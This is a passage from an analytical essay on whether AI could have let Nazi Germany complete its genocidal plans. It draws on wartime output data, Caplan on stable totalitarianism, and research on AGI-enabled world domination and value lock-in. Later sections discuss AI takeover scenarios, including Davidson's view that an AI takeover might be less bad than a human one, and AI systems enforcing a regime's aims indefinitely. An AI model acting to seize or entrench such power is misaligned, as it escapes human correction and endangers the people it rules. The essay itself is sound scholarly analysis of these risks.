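If Germany's plans stopped because it lost the war, extra guards and clerks would not have let it complete them. For AI to do so, it would have had to change who won, or make Germany so strong that no enemy remained to defeat it. The effect of AI therefore depends largely on which side has it.

### If both sides had AI

*The economics of World War II* (Mark Harrison, 1998) compares the output of the great powers on each side, measured as gross domestic product (the value of everything an economy produces in a year) at 1990 prices. The table uses corrected data because a spreadsheet error affected the published Soviet figures, as Harrison explains on his page *Economics of WW2*. The last column, calculated from his data, gives the factor by which Germany (with Austria) would have had to multiply its output for the Axis to match the Allies, if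 no other country's output had changed.

| Year | Allied output ($ billion) | Axis output ($ billion) | Allied-to-Axis ratio | Soviet-to-German ratio | Factor needed by Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1,798 | 911 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1942 | 1,862 | 903 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 1943 | 2,064 | 895 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 1944 | 2,325 | 748 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |

If AI had multiplied every country's output by ten in 1942, the Allies would have produced about $18.6 trillion and the Axis $9.0 trillion, leaving the ratio at 2.1 to 1. Both sides would have had far more weapons, but because the ratio would not have changed, Germany would probably still have lost, though it might have killed more people first.

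Equal gains in output might also have affected the two sides' armies differently. If robots had replaced soldiers and factory workers, population would have mattered less, and energy and raw materials more. In 1942, counting colonies and China, the Allies had 1.9 times the population of the Axis but seven times its territory, so this change would probably have helped them. But Harrison attributes Germany's early victories to surprise, speed and skill in concentrating its forces. If AI had helped attackers more than defenders, Germany might have won before the United States could mobilise. Which effect was stronger would have depended on what the weapons could do.

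### If only Germany had AI

To match the whole alliance, Germany would have had to triple its output in 1941 and more than quadruple it by 1944. The United States almost doubled its output between 1938 and 1944, while Germany's grew by about a quarter. Only a very powerful AI could have tripled an economy that quickly.

But Germany did not have to match the whole alliance to win in the east. The Allied total for 1941 includes the United States, which entered the war only that December. Without the United States and Japan, the two sides' output was almost equal. Britain and the Soviet Union produced $703 billion, and Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France $715 billion. These figures leave out the British Empire and American supplies, but they suggest that a fairly small advantage in the summer of 1941 could have helped Germany more than a much larger one in 1944.

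Economic output is an imperfect measure of military power. In 1942 Germany produced about 50 per cent more than the Soviet Union and, according to Harrison, could devote nearly all its military resources to the war in the east. Germany still lost at Stalingrad. The Soviet government had shifted 44 per cent of national output from civilian to military uses in two years, and it also received American and British aid. Harrison thinks Germany would have won if it had mobilised 60 per cent of its output and the Soviet Union only 30.

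The quality of the troops mattered too. According to Harrison, German and Japanese soldiers were so effective that Britain and the United States spent 1942 and 1943 building up a three-to-one advantage over the forces facing them. A country's level of development also mattered. China's output was larger than that of Japan and its colonies combined, but the Chinese economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937.

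Germany also gained less from its conquests than their total output would suggest. It extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poorer farming regions of the east. France alone supplied Germany with as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory did.

The factors in the table are therefore only a rough estimate of the advantage Germany needed. A technology can also decide a war without raising output much. Harrison notes that the Allies relied on quantity partly because they could not be sure that the atomic bomb would work. If Germany had been the only country with a weapon that powerful, the ratio of Allied to Axis output would have been a poor predictor of who would win.

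Germany would also have had to keep its advantage. Harrison describes improving weapons as a global process in which each country tried to stay a step ahead. In 1941 the Germans met Soviet tanks that were better than their own, but by 1943 the Germans had better ones. An AI system might have been harder to copy than a tank, or much easier if a spy could steal the software. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that analysts disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Some expect rivals to imitate the leader until its advantage erodes, while others think the leader could make its position permanent.

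### If only Germany's enemies had AI

Something like this happened on a small scale when British codebreakers used machines to help read German military messages. Harry Hinsley, who worked with them and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought their work had shortened the war by at least two years. Other historians think the effect was smaller.

AI could have greatly reduced the toll of the Holocaust by helping the Allies win sooner, but only if it had been decisive very early. Victory in early May 1944, a year before the actual date, would have prevented the deportation of the Jews of Hungary, but most of the Holocaust's eventual victims were dead by early 1943. To save them, the Allies would have had to win by the spring of 1942, when the Soviet Union was losing territory and the United States had barely begun to fight.

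### A regime with no enemies left

A regime that nobody could defeat would not face the limit on which the defeat explanation depends. One way to reach that position is conquest. Another is economic growth, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*

Economies that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson argues that after AGI, growth might instead keep accelerating. Suppose two economies of equal size each double in four years, then in two, then in one, but one starts two years later. When the second economy starts growing, the leader is 1.4 times as large. Five years later the leader is 2.8 times as large, although the delay is still two years. If such growth lasted long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. But Forethought concludes that this would happen only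 if the country tried hard to bring it about, and its analysis leaves out the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

A single AI project might come to dominate the world sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the first project to build it could gain enough of an advantage to do this unless others quickly restrained it.

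The economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) considers how long a totalitarian regime could last in a world without rivals. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat, while killing and repression eased in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

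His answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian state can last only if each new leader is as committed as the one before. A state with freer and more productive rivals has to let its future leaders learn from those rivals or fall behind, and what the leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals, so it could keep its officials ignorant of any alternative without losing a war or a technological race.

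A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which draws on Caplan, adds that people would have nowhere to emigrate under a world government. This would remove an important way to escape genocide. In October 1943, more than 7,000 Jews escaped from occupied Denmark to neutral Sweden. Under a hostile world government, they would have had no neutral country to flee to.

Caplan's personal judgement, published on Econlib (2008), is that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. That reply partly misses Caplan's claim, since a regime that fell after 1,500 years would still count in his estimate. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy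 also thinks that even if a world government existed, it would probably not become totalitarian within a century or two.

AI could solve the problem of succession more thoroughly than any technology Caplan had in mind. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution could keep many copies of a detailed digital record of its aims and compare the copies to correct errors. AI systems would carry out those aims and check one another, and the institution could restore an earlier version of any system that drifted. These systems would not age, so they would not need successors. The paper concludes that an institution strong enough to defend itself against every outside threat could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

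AI might allow a lasting institution to pursue genocide persistently, but this assumes that developers can make AI systems pursue a given aim reliably. Such an institution could also use AI to enforce a ban on genocide just as persistently.

These arguments explain why people who accept the defeat explanation may find a centralised world more dangerous than a divided one. If foreign armies stopped the killing, a world without them has lost its main protection. The regime can reach everyone and has as many years as it needs. Those who accept the capacity explanation have less reason to worry about centralisation itself, because a world government with too few police would also struggle to confine tens of millions of people, although AI might make up for the shortage of police.

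### Whether rivals make people safer

Rivalry between states also leads to war, and war often precedes genocide. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff found that genocide or the mass killing of political opponents began during 35 of 126 internal wars and regime collapses that started between 1955 and 1997.

Nazi Germany fits the pattern. Until 1941 it pressed its Jews to emigrate, and turned to systematic mass murder only during the war. When Hitler authorised the killing of hospital patients in the autumn of 1939, he backdated the document to 1 September, the day he invaded Poland. Without enemies, Germany might never have tried to starve Soviet cities.

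AI might make this danger worse. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that competition is leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate.

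But Harff's cases do not show that a world government would prevent genocide. She studied internal wars and collapses, which could still happen if there were only one state. If a province tried to secede, the government might respond with massacres, and there would be no foreign power to stop them. Her study also cannot show how much war raises the risk, because it includes no peaceful countries for comparison. The case for abolishing rivalry is stronger for plans like Backe's, which depended on war between states, than for killings that grow out of civil conflict.

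Regimes can also stop killing without a foreign army forcing them to, as most of the perpetrators in Conley and Hazlett's data did. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual ways totalitarian states have fallen. Caplan would reply that the example of freer countries helped to cause such changes, but the events after Stalin's death in March 1953 suggest that it was not always needed. Within a month, his successors had freed a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom he had accused of plotting to kill Soviet leaders, and had announced an amnesty for about 1.2 million prisoners. They acted too quickly for the example of freer countries to be the main reason, and they had lived in fear of Stalin themselves.

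This is good evidence that a ruler's death can end terror by itself. It is less reassuring about a regime that runs on AI, because the institution Finnveden et al. describe would have no such successors. Policy could still change if the ruler changed his mind, or if his original instructions allowed others to revise them.

A ruler of the world might also have no wish to kill anyone. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson expects a person who seizes power to be worse than average, perhaps vengeful or sadistic. But he points out that many people do harm to get or keep something, and that a secure ruler with plenty of everything would have less reason to. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because AI seems less likely to be cruel for its own sake. He admits, though, that future systems may be less kind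 than today's because developers will train them mostly to complete tasks.

Security and abundance would not have protected the Jews, however. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to remake human beings or to remove those who could not be remade. A government that kills for such reasons has no obvious reason to stop when it feels safe. Whether a world without rivals is more dangerous therefore depends a great deal on who rules it, and people living under that ruler would have no way to correct a bad outcome.

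### Limits on machines or a balance of powers

The capacity explanation supports limits on automating coercion. A government could require that arrests be made by human officers, cap the number of armed robots its police may own, or require military AI to refuse illegal orders. Few German policemen refused to kill, so requiring people might help mainly because a government would have to find so many of them.

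If military defeat is why the largest planned genocides were not completed, that is a reason to keep several independent powers, each able to defend itself and willing to take in refugees. That would mean preventing any one country from gaining a lasting monopoly on advanced AI, perhaps by sharing the technology with allies, and being wary of proposals to put the world's armed forces under one command. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is worth the risk because it could help with other catastrophes, but admits that it does not know how to weigh that benefit against the risk.

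A balance of powers protects people only if one of those powers intervenes. Britain declared war after Germany invaded Poland, and the Soviet Union fought because Germany attacked it. The Allies did not go to war to save the Jews. A government that murders a minority at home and leaves its neighbours alone might never face a foreign army, however many independent powers there are. Limits on automated policing would protect that minority better, provided the government had accepted them before it turned against the group and could not easily repeal them.

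The remedies can also work against each other. If a democracy refused to automate its army while a hostile regime went ahead, only the regime would have military AI. Governments could limit the use of robots against civilians and still allow them to defend borders, but a hostile ruler could use the same machines for either task. A treaty binding every country would avoid one-sided restraint. Someone would have to enforce it, though, and an enforcer stronger than all the states together would be the kind of world power Caplan fears. Inspectors without an army would be safer, but they would depend on independent states to act on their findings.
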